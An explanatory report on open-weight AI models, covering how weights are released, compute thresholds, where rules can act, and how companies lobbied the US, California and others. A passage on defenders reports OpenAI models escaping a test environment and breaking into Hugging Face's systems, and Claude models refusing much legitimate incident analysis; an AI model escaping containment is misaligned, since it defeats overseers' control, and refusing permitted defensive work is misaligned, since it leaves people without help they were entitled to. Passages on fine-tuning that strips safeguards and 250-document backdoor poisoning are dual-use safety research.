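# Open-Weight AI Models: What Companies Advise Governments and How National Rules Differ

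## What open-weight release is and which rules can reach it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers of the best-known AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models, keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Since 2023 a growing number of companies, many of the leading ones now Chinese, have published the parameters of highly capable models, and governments have had to decide whether such models need rules of their own. The United States, the European Union and China have answered differently. The AI companies that advise them have conflicting commercial interests, because models that anyone can download compete with models whose developers sell access.

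### Weights and the forms of release

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that the calculation uses. Training adjusts them, and once training ends they determine how the model behaves. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

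Developers differ in how much of this they hand over.

| Form of release | What the user receives | What control the developer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model (Claude, GPT-5) | Answers, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Nearly all of it: the developer can change the model, filter requests, log use, close accounts and withdraw the service |
| Open-weight model (Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek) | The weights and a licence | The training data and usually the training code, plus whatever the licence allows it to enforce in court |
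| Open-source model (OLMo, Pythia) | The weights under a free licence, with enough code and data information to study and rebuild the model | Its name and its future versions |

People often call open-weight models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum, with developers such as Nvidia publishing much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Few prominent developers release everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition, asks for. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, cannot trace its training sources,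 audit the data for bias or reproduce the result, and the same limits apply to a regulator who downloads the weights.

A licence is the only form of control that survives publication, and it is weaker than it looks. Moonshot lets people use and modify Kimi K3, but a company that runs models as a service for others must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use once its group's revenue passes 20 million US dollars in twelve months. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, called this a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence. Willison compared the wording with that of an earlier Kimi model's licence and found that Moonshot had dropped that description and tightened the terms. Lawyers also disagree on whether copyright covers weights, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that @IT's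 *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has a legal claim of uncertain strength, which is useful mainly against companies large enough to be worth suing.

### What publication makes irreversible

The dispute over open weights arises because, once a developer has published weights, nobody can recall them, update the copies other people hold, or monitor what those people do with them.

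Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* puts it. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives real help to people who write malware. If the model is closed, the developer can change it for every user at once, search its logs for similar earlier requests and shut the accounts behind them. If the model is open-weight, the developer can take down its own download page and publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work and anyone can pass them on.

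Many users want the weights for this reason. A company can run the model entirely on machines it controls, so confidential material never reaches a third party. *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's guidance for businesses, treats this as a principal advantage. The developer also cannot take the model away. AI Central noted that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, every application built on them had to migrate or break, whereas users of downloaded models do not depend on such decisions. But the user takes over the work a closed provider does, including security, safeguards and the monitoring of use. A hospital will probably do that work, but someone who wants the model for a crime will not. The developer cannot give the hospital this privacy without also giving it to the criminal.

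### Fine-tuning, distillation and marginal risk

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of new examples. A common technique, LoRA, trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so users can adapt a general model to a specialised task in hours on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, sometimes by accident. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it, and standard evaluations often failed to flag the change. Safety test results for a published model therefore apply to the version its developer released, and may not hold for versions that others derive from it.

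Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It does not require access to the other model's weights, so a closed model can be distilled as well as an open one, provided its developer does not notice and cut off the account. RedMonk observed that developers who object to distillation have mostly complained of a breach of their terms of service, because the copyright position is so unclear. The practice is part of the debate over open weights because the White House has accused Chinese companies of distilling American models illicitly. Proposals aimed at Chinese models tend to involve both distillation and open weights, although a rule against distillation concerns how a company made its model and a rule on open weights concerns what it does with the model afterwards.

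Marginal risk is the danger that a released model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Estimating it means comparing the situation with the release to the situation without it, and much of the argument is about what to include in the second. If a model that helps with cyberattacks appears a month after an equally capable open-weight model from another developer, its marginal risk is close to zero because attackers could already have used the earlier one. But if a government compares each release only with the one before, each step may look harmless while the total danger grows considerably. Comparing the model with a world without AI overstates its marginal risk, because that comparison includes help attackers could get from textbooks, search engines or a closed model.

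### From Llama to Kimi K3

Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models begins with Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, and Meta's Llama series remained the most prominent of them for almost two years. During that time, governments could think of open weights as the product of an American company that was some way behind the leading developers.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had announced its first model of this kind four months earlier. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that the release briefly made DeepSeek's app the most popular in Apple's US store, caused Nvidia's shares to lose almost a fifth of their value within days, and led other Chinese companies to step up their own open-weight work. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss,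 its first open-weight model since GPT-2 in 2019, after a delay it made citing safety concerns. Meta moved away from open release in April 2026, when it kept the weights of its new leading model, Muse Spark, private.

Kimi K3 made the matter urgent in Washington. Moonshot put the model on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quoted one observer who thought the American laboratories were "clearly worried" because their chief executives were lobbying against open-weight models. The article also warned that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability. By the end of July the White House had hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November,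 according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put that model 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, somewhat less than the four-month average that Epoch AI, a research institute, had measured earlier in the year. Governments therefore have roughly three to four months between a capability's first appearance in a closed service and its release in a file that nobody can withdraw.

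### Training compute

A rule for the most capable models needs some way to pick them out, preferably before anyone has tested them. Several laws use training compute for this: the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a simple approximation serves:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

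Motif 3, a model on which Motif Technologies (2026), in *Motif 3*, published a technical report, makes a convenient example. It has 314 billion parameters in total but uses only 13.2 billion of them for any one token, because each of its specialised layers contains 384 sub-networks ("experts") and selects eight. The developer trained it on about 12.5 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (13.2 × 10⁹) × (12.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP

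Using the total parameter count by mistake would give about 2.4 × 10²⁵, roughly 24 times the correct figure, which is enough to wrongly place a model above a legal threshold.

The formula has weaknesses as a basis for law. The token count normally covers only the first and largest phase of training, and later phases are growing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for example, describes the newer model as Kimi K3 with substantially more compute spent on later training. A more serious weakness is that developers learn to build more capable models with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, 4.9 × 10²⁴ in 2025. On Epoch's index of general capability, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 about 126, so a fixed threshold between the two compute figures would cover GPT-4 but not the more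 capable gpt-oss-120b. Some harms also do not require a large model. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out that people make abusive sexual images with open models of well under 10 billion parameters.

### Where a government can act

That remark comes from NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which weighs release bans, licences, export controls, monitoring and government support for openness. Such measures can apply at seven points in a model's life.

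| Point | What a rule there can do | What it cannot do once copies exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Make developers report large training runs or leave out dangerous data | Change a model that people already hold |
| Testing before release | Reveal a dangerous capability while the developer can still withhold the weights | Undo a release; a late test can only inform and warn |
| Publication | Forbid a release, require a licence for it, or spread it over stages | Remove copies that users have stored or that sites abroad offer |
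| Hosting | Make companies that run the model for others check customers, keep logs or drop the model | Reach people who run it on their own machines |
| Business use | Bar or limit use by companies that a regulator can inspect | Stop users who hide, or who live under another law |
| Public purchasing | Keep a model out of government systems, or favour it there | Bind anyone who does not sell to the state |
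| Export | Require a licence before a developer passes unpublished weights abroad | Bring back what foreigners have downloaded |

A developer can limit a model's cybersecurity abilities during training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity data from the training material. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that, by the company's own figures, the released version solves 81 per cent of the problems in a hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the restriction. The reduction is modest, and a user with suitable data could try to reverse it by fine-tuning.

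Testing before release requires a period when the model exists but its weights are still private. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after it began offering the model through its own service, and those of K3.1 Pro after 12 days. This resembles a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step as evidence comes in. One commenter urged NTIA to have developers withhold weights until a period of controlled access had shown no substantial harm, but it is doubtful that 11 days would be long enough to show this. RedMonk found that such delays have grown across the industry, though increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews. Testing after publication can still help defenders and buyers, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2 after the Chinese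 company Z.ai had published it, and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though well short of the best closed American models.

A ban on publication is the most direct measure and, by NTIA's account, the one with the widest side effects. It would deny the models to researchers who study their safety and might drive investment to countries with looser rules. If other countries able to build such models did not adopt similar bans, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

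Hosting deserves more attention than it usually gets, because not everyone who can download a model can run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's configuration for serving Kimi K3 lists 64 or more specialised processors, and that the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for at least eight of a recent Nvidia type. Most people who use Kimi K3 therefore have to rent it from a company that owns such machines, and seven providers already offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter when the weights came out. A rule for hosts would reach a large part of the model's ordinary use, at least where the hosts fall under the government's jurisdiction. But the rule would limit access to any given capability less over time, as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding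 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

Rules on business use and public purchasing work because companies and agencies can be found, are audited and have something to lose. Some companies avoid certain models even without a ban. Several people told Understanding AI that their organisations could not use Alibaba's Qwen models or other Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. Rules on use and purchasing can shape a market and protect sensitive systems, but they do little to stop a determined attacker, who would ignore them.

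Export control is the type of rule least suited to open weights. It assumes that an official can review a transfer from a sender to a recipient across a border and refuse it. Publishing weights on the internet makes them available in every country at once, so a government would have to apply export control to the developer before the upload, which makes it a rule on publication.

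## How companies advise governments, and whether the advice shapes the rules

Officials who choose among these seven points depend on AI companies for much of what they know about the models. Companies advise them through several channels, and outsiders can check far more of the advice given through some channels than through others.

| Channel | What outsiders can read afterwards | What they usually cannot learn |
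| --- | --- | --- |
| Written consultation | Each comment, with its author and date, and sometimes a report that answers them | What the same companies said in meetings |
| Testimony | A transcript, including the lawmakers' questions | What lobbyists told the lawmakers' staff |
| Open letter | The text and the signatories | Who drafted it, and why others declined |
| Private briefing | Press leaks, and lobbying reports on money and topics | What anyone asked for |
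| Testing agreement | An announcement, sometimes a summary of results | The terms, and what the developer changed as a result |
| Drafting of a code, as with the EU's Code of Practice | Successive drafts | Which participant brought about which change |

A public record lets people compare what a company asked for at different times. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the United States should create an agency to license the development of the most capable models. Ten months later, OpenAI (2024) told the US government in writing that it strongly supported a voluntary approach. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for private briefings. US lobbying law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spent and on which subjects, but not what they asked for. Outsiders learn even less about Chinese developers' meetings with their government.

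### The NTIA inquiry of 2024

The fullest public record of company advice on open weights comes from an inquiry held in 2024 by NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden had told the department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of "dual-use foundation models", and on how the government should respond. The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. NTIA published its questions on 26 February 2024 and asked for answers by 27 March. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that this was too little time.

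NTIA counted 332 written comments and made them public. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the total as 362. None of the large companies discussed below asked for a general ban on publishing weights. They disagreed about which models deserved scrutiny and how far the government should go if a model proved dangerous.

OpenAI advised that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create should assess them for catastrophic risks and put safeguards in place before release, whether or not they intend to publish the weights. It did not want the same expected of developers of cheaper models, because the assessment could use up much of a small developer's budget and the models seemed much less likely to cause a catastrophe. For open-weight models, it said the tests should also cover the ways a malicious user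 could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

Microsoft (2024) mostly wanted voluntary frameworks and assessments of marginal risk, and suggested that developers consider staged release. But it accepted that some capabilities, such as real help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, might justify restricting exports or requiring a licence for the model or the computers running it. It also distinguished rules based on a model's availability, which suit a government worried about the spread of dangerous models, from rules based on its software licence, which suit a government that wants to exempt free software from some duty.

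Meta (2024) asked NTIA to emphasize the value of American open models to the economy and national security. It also asked NTIA to support common testing standards, American leadership in international talks and a federal law that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Meta argued that if the United States restricted its own companies, other countries would fill the gap. It compared such limits to the export controls on encryption in early web browsers, many of which the government later rolled back. It also argued that secrecy gives a false sense of security because closed models can leak. Yet Meta conceded that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced". It had shared Audiobox, a model that could help people impersonate voices, only with a small group of researchers.

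In its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), Google stressed that it releases both the closed Gemini and the smaller open-weight Gemma. It asked for a rigorous assessment of benefits and risks, and warned that open models might accelerate harms such as deepfakes and disinformation, a passage that NTIA later quoted. Hugging Face (2024), whose website hosts most of the well-known open-weight models, asked the government to treat widely sold and widely shared models in much the same way. It wanted developers to build in safety from the start, for instance by removing malware from training data, and it compared models designed for harassment to malware.

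Anthropic's role in this inquiry is less clear. The Open Source Initiative's selection of comments includes none from Anthropic, but the company may still have filed one, since the selection also omits OpenAI's comment. NTIA's report cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a September 2023 document on how the company handles dangerous capabilities, as one of the frameworks on which industry norms might build.

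NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, including measurements of how long open models take to match closed ones, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to models. An appendix illustrates how a decision might work. If someone with a master's degree could use a model to make a weapon from materials that specialist suppliers sell without legal restriction, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials.

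NTIA admitted that under this plan, the evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the model. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) had asked the government to prevent the wide release of high-risk weights, but NTIA did not recommend that step.

So the result suited Meta and was compatible with what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face had asked for, but that doesn't mean the companies produced it. The idea of marginal risk shows how hard it is to tell. Stanford HAI (2024), an academic institute, asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. NTIA did so, and quoted the request in its notes along with similar ones from several other groups. But NTIA had already asked, in questions that Hugging Face copied into its reply, how the risks of published weights compare with those of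 unpublished ones and how long open models take to catch up. The comments may have sharpened NTIA's thinking, but it was considering these issues before it received them.

Good evidence of influence would show what officials intended before the advice arrived and that they then changed course as the adviser had asked. The case is stronger if the change is specific, few others had asked for it, and the officials credit the adviser. NTIA's inquiry offers little of this evidence because the agency published no draft conclusions before it read the comments.

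### From an open docket to closed briefings

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and commissioned an AI Action Plan to replace his predecessor's policy. In February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which actions to prioritize. The request listed broad topics, including open-source development, whereas NTIA had asked dozens of detailed questions. The comment period closed on 15 March, and in April the government published the slightly more than 10,000 comments it had received.

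The 10,000 submissions for the Action Plan of July 2025 were an excellent record of what companies wanted, but a worse record than NTIA's inquiry of what the advice achieved. NTIA explained the arguments for and against each option and named the commenters who made them, whereas the Action Plan doesn't attribute its recommendations to particular comments. With so many submissions, almost any recommendation will match somebody's request, so a match doesn't show that the request influenced the plan.

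In 2026 the process became less public. An executive order of 2 June gave the administration 60 days to produce a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine advanced models before release. Officials went over the framework with companies on 4 August, but the White House does not plan to publish it, three people told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The order also makes the government's tests of models' cyber capabilities classified.

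The press has had to piece together even the list of participants in the White House talks. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and unnamed smaller companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) included Google but not Microsoft. Axios' sources said the participants discussed open-source models but didn't say what anyone proposed. Nvidia's staff took part. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in Washington the week before.

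A more important uncertainty is whether the framework was still a draft when the companies met with officials. Forlini described the companies as reviewing a current draft, while Axios called the framework recently completed. If it was a draft, those at the meeting had a chance to change the rules that uninvited companies did not. If it was final, the officials were only explaining it, and whatever influence the companies had came earlier. Outsiders cannot tell which it was. They also cannot check whether Nvidia argued for leaving open models out, whether OpenAI or Anthropic argued for including them, or whether anyone present spoke for the researchers and small companies who rely on downloaded weights. Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that rules for such an important technology cannot be both secret and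 voluntary.

Some of the secrecy may be justified. If a test of hacking skill were published, developers would learn how to pass it and attackers would learn what to look for. That is a reason to keep the tests confidential, but it does not obviously apply to the list of companies consulted or to their written proposals.

### How advice changed a bill: California's SB 1047

California is a better case for tracing influence because its legislature publishes successive versions of a bill. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. A later version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including the ability to carry out a "full shutdown".

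The early text extended the shutdown duty to copies and derivative models. Developers and investors who favoured open weights objected that nobody could guarantee the shutdown of a model that strangers had downloaded, so the duty would in effect forbid publishing weights. Wiener replied that he had not intended the duty to cover copies outside the developer's possession, and in June 2024 he announced amendments to make that clear. The final text limited the duty to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controls.

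The critics clearly changed the wording here, but if Wiener's account of his intentions is right, they may not have changed the policy. No single company can claim credit for the change, because so many people had raised the point.

The amendments of August 2024 are easier to attribute, and few cases in AI policy have evidence this good. In July, Anthropic wrote to Wiener, the bill's author, offering its support if he changed the bill. It wanted the state to hold developers responsible when their precautions failed and harm followed, and to police those precautions less in advance. It also wanted him to drop a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The August version removed the regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, though not all of them.

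Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it said it was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued mainly that Congress, not a state, should regulate such risks. Meta was concerned about open release, even after the shutdown amendment, because a developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic uses of versions other people made from its model.

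Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had wanted this outcome, but Newsom's stated reasons differed from OpenAI's. He wrote that California might well need to act without waiting for Congress, and objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The companies may have persuaded him in private, but the published letters don't show it, and other opponents, including several of California's members of Congress, had also urged a veto. There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic changed the bill's text, but much weaker evidence that anyone in particular caused the veto.

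### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulated industry bends the rules to serve itself at the public's expense. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, and others apply the term to the developers of closed models. They argue, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, that rules meant for safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar charge before the current administration took office, warning NTIA in 2024 about claims against open models from AI companies that want to insulate themselves from competition.

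Most of the companies also signed an open letter in favour of open weights on 24 July 2026. PPC Land counted 77 names on it.

| Company | How it earns money from AI | Its advice on open weights | Fit with its interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Warns that developers lose control of published weights; says it has never advocated a ban; did not sign | Partial |
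| OpenAI | Sells access to closed models; also publishes gpt-oss | Assess the costliest models, open or closed; signed | Partial |
| Google | Sells closed models and cloud computing; also publishes Gemma | Assess benefits and risks; signed | Good |
| Meta | Mostly through advertising | Keep open release free; signed | Good in 2024, weaker since |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing for models of both kinds | Voluntary frameworks, with licences possible in extreme cases; signed | Good |
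| Nvidia | Sells chips to anyone who trains or runs models | Promotes open models; signed | Good |
| Hugging Face | Hosts open models and sells services around them | Treat widely sold and widely shared models alike; signed | Good |

Advice that suits a company's business can still be right. OpenAI told NTIA that in 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API, partly because the income paid for its research and partly because it could respond to misuse. Both reasons supported the same decision, and an outsider cannot tell how much each one mattered. Similarly, Nvidia may sincerely believe that open models are good for science, and it would also sell more chips if everybody ran their own models.

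Cases where a company's advice doesn't fit its commercial interests are somewhat more informative. A ban on open-weight models would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied that the company ever advocated one. OpenAI signed the July letter even though it also sells closed models and was warning Washington at the time about distillation and the risks of powerful open weights. Meta signed three months after it had kept the weights of its own leading model private. These cases count against the simplest version of the charge, that each company's advice follows mechanically from its revenue. But they are weak evidence, because signing a general letter commits a company to little, and a company can reject a ban while asking for narrower rules that would still help it.

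The strongest point in Sacks's favour is that rules that look neutral can benefit closed developers. A law might require every developer of a highly capable model to reduce the model's dangers before release. OpenAI itself told NTIA that the developer of an open-weight model may be unable to rely on filters and account checks, so such a law could allow the release of a closed model but block an equally capable open one. Supporters of the law would answer, perhaps rightly, that the two releases differ in risk, but the closed developer would still gain.

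But capture also requires that the companies get what they want, and on open weights they mostly haven't. NTIA recommended no restrictions, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The restriction that did take effect applied to a closed developer. On 12 June 2026, The Next Web reports, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two most capable models, and the company switched them off worldwide because it could not practically check every user's nationality. Anthropic objected that other companies' models already offered the same capability, which is the kind of marginal-risk argument that defenders of open weights usually make.

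Anthropic and OpenAI have not always asked for the same rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill that would require independent tests every six months and public reports, with civil penalties for noncompliance. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions. Large developers can bear the costs of compliance more easily than small ones, so Anthropic's choice is consistent with wanting to burden its rivals. But the provisions would also have burdened Anthropic, and OpenAI evidently saw no advantage in them.

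There is still little systematic research on AI lobbying. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies gain influence. Fifteen described agenda-setting (steering officials towards some problems and away from others), and thirteen described direct advocacy. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals over others, whereas Sacks fears it will produce heavy rules. Such interviews record what informed people believe about influence, so they cannot establish that a company changed a particular law.

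Documents can help show whether a company's advice shaped a rule. In 2023 the magazine *Time* used freedom-of-information requests to obtain a paper in which OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as inherently high-risk. The text that the European Parliament approved that June no longer contained the wording OpenAI had objected to. But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on the developers of such systems, so the paper cannot establish how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

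## The case for leaving open weights free of special restrictions

Supporters of open weights responded to talk of bans in the summer of 2026 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Jensen Huang shared the letter on 24 July in his first post on X, and Microsoft had "shepherded" it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter does not mention China, but it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

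### Access, competition and control

The signatories first argue that open weights widen access, because a start-up, university or public agency can download a capable model without bearing the cost of training one, and save expensive frontier models for the few tasks that need them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that running a model on the device avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server, which matters for an electric car or a search-and-rescue drone. That is a good argument for small models, but the dispute in Washington is mostly about models far too large to run on a drone.

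The argument about competition depends on the companies that host models. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, and rivalry among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* gives this as a main reason why Chinese models sell. The licence can limit this rivalry. Moonshot, for example, makes large hosts sign a separate agreement for Kimi K3, which gives it some control over who competes. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese models carry one of two standard permissive licences, MIT or Apache 2.0, compared with 29 per cent of American ones. Chinese developers therefore currently do more than American ones to enable the competition that the letter praises.

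Customers who use open weights also keep control of their data and any training they have added to the model. No supplier can switch the model off the way Anthropic did with its two most capable models in June 2026.

### The concession, and what defenders need

The signatories then concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer has published the weights, it no longer controls them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that prohibition is the wrong response. But governments could use milder measures, such as tests before release or a period of monitored access, and the signatories don't discuss either in the letter. They prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is hard to reconcile with their concession, because if a government waits until a model has demonstrably caused harm, its rule can only cover later models.

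A supporter could reply that governments regulate most technologies this way, and that rules based on feared harms would stop many harmless releases for each dangerous one. This reply is weaker the worse the first demonstrated harm is likely to be. It seems fairly convincing for fraud or spam, but not for a biological weapon.

The signatories' alternative to prohibition is to give defenders models as capable as those attackers use. They had a recent example from July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings recounts that Hugging Face first turned to Claude models for help analysing the intrusion, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself.

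The incident shows that a closed model's safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender at a bad moment. It also counts against the view that keeping weights private is enough for safety, since the intruders were models still in their own developer's possession. But a closed developer could arrange in advance for its models to refuse vetted security teams less often, which would remove part of the problem without publishing the weights. The teams would still have to send their attack logs to another company. One incident also can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more.

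### The comparison with open-source software

The letter opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who published code that others could study and improve. Their successors' work now supports most of the internet. The signatories base their main claim about safety on this history, arguing that openness made software more secure than secrecy did and may do the same for AI. AI News (2026) objected that they cite no figures on the discovery of flaws to support the claim about AI.

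The comparison holds for testing, because anyone with the weights can question a model millions of times, record what happens inside it, and alter it to see what changes, without asking the developer's permission or risking a closed account. In 2025, for example, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet, even if those subjects had nothing to do with the task.

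The comparison with open-source software also holds for reuse, though less completely. According to the Manhattan Institute, 151,448 models on Hugging Face derive from Alibaba's Qwen. Programmers who improve open-source software can usually offer their changes back to the common version, but an improvement to a Qwen variant mostly stays in that variant. The next Qwen comes from a company that can pay to train it.

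Model weights are harder to inspect than source code, because nobody can read through hundreds of billions of them and work out what the model will do. In this respect they are more like a compiled program. Outsiders therefore tend to find a flaw only if they try an input that triggers it. Research from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which the Manhattan Institute cites, showed that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. It may be impossible to verify that a published model has no backdoor. Access to the training data would help, but most open-weight developers do not release it.

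The comparison with open-source software is weakest for repair. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open-source systems have proven more secure partly because people can easily upgrade to the latest version. Plenty of people never update their software, but a flaw in a web server endangers the person who runs it, so that person has a reason to install the update. A model's ability to write malware endangers other people, and someone who values that ability will keep the old copy. The comparison works better for flaws that hurt the user, such as the insecure code that CrowdStrike found, because most users would gladly switch to a repaired version.

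### Distillation

Tom's Hardware observed that only one passage in the letter, near the end, does not concern open weights. In it, the signatories describe distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them. Two days earlier, a White House official had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

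Much distillation is uncontroversial, since developers often train small models on the outputs of their own large ones. The word "unlawful" is the difficulty, because the law on distillation is so unsettled that readers with opposite views of the Moonshot affair could both agree with the passage. That may be how OpenAI could sign the letter while warning Washington about distillation.

Zuckerberg goes further in his essay. He wants American policy to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Taken literally, this would let a competitor train on a closed model's answers against the developer's wishes, as long as the competitor didn't get them by fraud.

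### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

The first version of the letter had 25 signatories. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the list roughly doubled within a day, with OpenAI and Google among the additions, and reached 77 by 28 July. Amazon had not signed by then, but it had by 2 August, when Willison put the total at 235. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the page that hosts the letter, put the total above 270 the next day, and Anthropic is not among the signatories.

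These companies want open models for different reasons. Nvidia and AMD sell chips. Huang said in January 2026 that open models generated one in four tokens, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that companies running such models on their own machines have no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's, unlike Google or Amazon. Forlini added that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers over time. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Together AI can rent out computing for models that somebody else paid to develop.

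All the model developers among the first 25, including Meta, Mistral and Reflection, had already published weights. Companies that build products on other people's models want low prices and the freedom to adapt those models. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which sells AI tools for making software, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Venture funds back start-ups that struggle to pay for frontier models, and research groups such as EleutherAI need weights to study.

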